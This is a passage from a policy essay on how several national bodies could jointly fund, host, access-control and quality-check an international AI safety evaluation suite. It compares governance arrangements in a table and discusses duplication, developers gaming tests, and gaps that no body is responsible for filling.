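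The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore is a plausible host for *building and maintaining* the suite. It already maintains Moonshot and has had a Chinese member. Teams in each country would write tasks for their own language instead of translating everything from English, since fraud in Nairobi differs from fraud in Shanghai.

If China withdrew, Mandarin speakers elsewhere could take over its tasks, and the Network has already tested agents in Mandarin without a Chinese institute. Those speakers would probably know less about Chinese payment apps and the tricks criminals use on them. Evaluators could keep testing Chinese open models they had already downloaded.

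The suite would suffer more if Singapore, the neutral host, withdrew, because the code and the people who run it are there. The mirrors would keep the software available, but another team would need months to learn it. The funders should therefore name a second host at the start and pay its engineers to run the suite at least once a year.

*Deciding access.* Anyone could download the public tasks. Each national team would keep its hidden tasks and decide which developers to test. To keep a hidden set available if its team withdrew, the team could leave an encrypted copy with a UN office and split the key into three parts, held by the team, the UN office and the Singaporean host. Any two parts would open the file, so if the Chinese team left, the others could still use its tasks. The Chinese government might refuse these terms, since two outside bodies could open the file without its consent,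 and the suite would then lose those tasks if China withdrew. An American team might need an export licence to deposit its tasks.

Several bodies could share the job of *vouching for quality*. Evaluators in each country would follow the same protocol and publish their results for every public task. If American and Chinese evaluators got very different scores for the same model, they could compare the records and find out whether the settings, the graders or the model version had caused the difference. The UN's scientific panel could review whether the suite measures what it is supposed to. If one government withdrew, a bank in another country could still use everyone else's results, though the government that left might no longer accept them.

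### Comparing the candidates

The table compares this divided arrangement with the other candidates. The entries are rough judgements, and those for acceptability are the least certain because neither the US nor China has had to decide on most of these proposals.

| Candidate | Money | Competence | Acceptability to both powers | Continuity | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Good in Britain, modest in the United States | High | Fair for open tools, low for hidden tests and verdicts | Can change with a new government | To their own governments, not foreign users |
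| Companies and foundations | Fast, but follows funders' needs | High for tools they use themselves | Fair for open tools, low for verdicts | Depends on donors and a few maintainers | To boards and funders |
| Intergovernmental organisations | Could collect dues, but none does so for safety tools | Strong on policy, weak on software | Highest for the UN, low for rival blocs' own bodies | Slow to start, often long-lasting | To member governments |
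| A US-China arrangement | Ample if both governments want it | High | High while relations are good | Low, because a trade dispute could end it | To two governments, with no say for others |
| Several bodies with separate jobs | Several payers, but someone has to organise them | High if each does what it knows | Fairly high for open tools, mixed for hidden tests | Can survive a withdrawal if a second host is ready | Clear for each job, weak for the whole |

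The divided arrangement does best on continuity and worst on accountability because no single government can stop it or correct it.

### Duplication, mismatched tests and neglected gaps

Critics of divided arrangements expect bodies to duplicate one another's work. François and colleagues found that open safety tools often did duplicate one another. The police studies found little duplication, but police departments cover separate districts, while anyone can write a content filter for use worldwide. A public list of planned work would help, though nobody could force a company to consult it. Some duplication is also worthwhile. Two graders built by separate teams are less likely to miss the same problems, and a second framework is a useful backup if the first loses its funding.

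*Incompatible standards* are a more serious problem. A developer might have to pass three different fraud tests, or might look for the easiest one and advertise that score. Climate policy has had similar trouble. Ostrom describes companies that apparently began making a powerful greenhouse gas mainly to earn credits for destroying it. She also cites a study of 93 climate projects that found most of the consultants hired to check them lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each. Organisations that vouch for AI systems could become just as careless if developers choose and pay them.

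Common protocols and published results would make it easier to spot a weak test. Developers could also register in advance which tests they intend to take, so they can't quietly leave out a bad score. Ostrom replied to critics that many of the same problems would exist under a global treaty. That is partly true here, since developers would also try to game a single official test. But a single test gives everyone the same score to argue about, so the divided arrangement needs a common set of tasks as well as a common protocol.

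The hardest objection to answer is that nobody is responsible for gaps between the bodies' jobs. Each body can do its own job properly and something important can still be left out, as happened with the open benchmark for child safety. Orchestration makes this worse, because the organisation in the middle cannot order anyone to fill a gap, and voters can't remove the people who ignore it. Abbott and colleagues reply that long chains of delegation also leave voters with little real control, and that where delegation isn't possible, orchestration should be compared with having no governance at all. This is a reasonable defence of a voluntary arrangement between the United States and China, which are unlikely to give any outside body power over them. Friendly countries have little excuse for relying on one, because they could sign a contract with one another and hold someone to it.

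The five funders in the example could do this by setting aside a tenth of their budget for gaps, asking the panel of researchers to name the most urgent one each year, and paying a particular team to fill it by a fixed date. With a budget of $4 million, that would be $400,000 a year, perhaps enough for a small benchmark but not for a classifier that needs illegal images and special legal permission. A government would have to take responsibility for a gap of that size.
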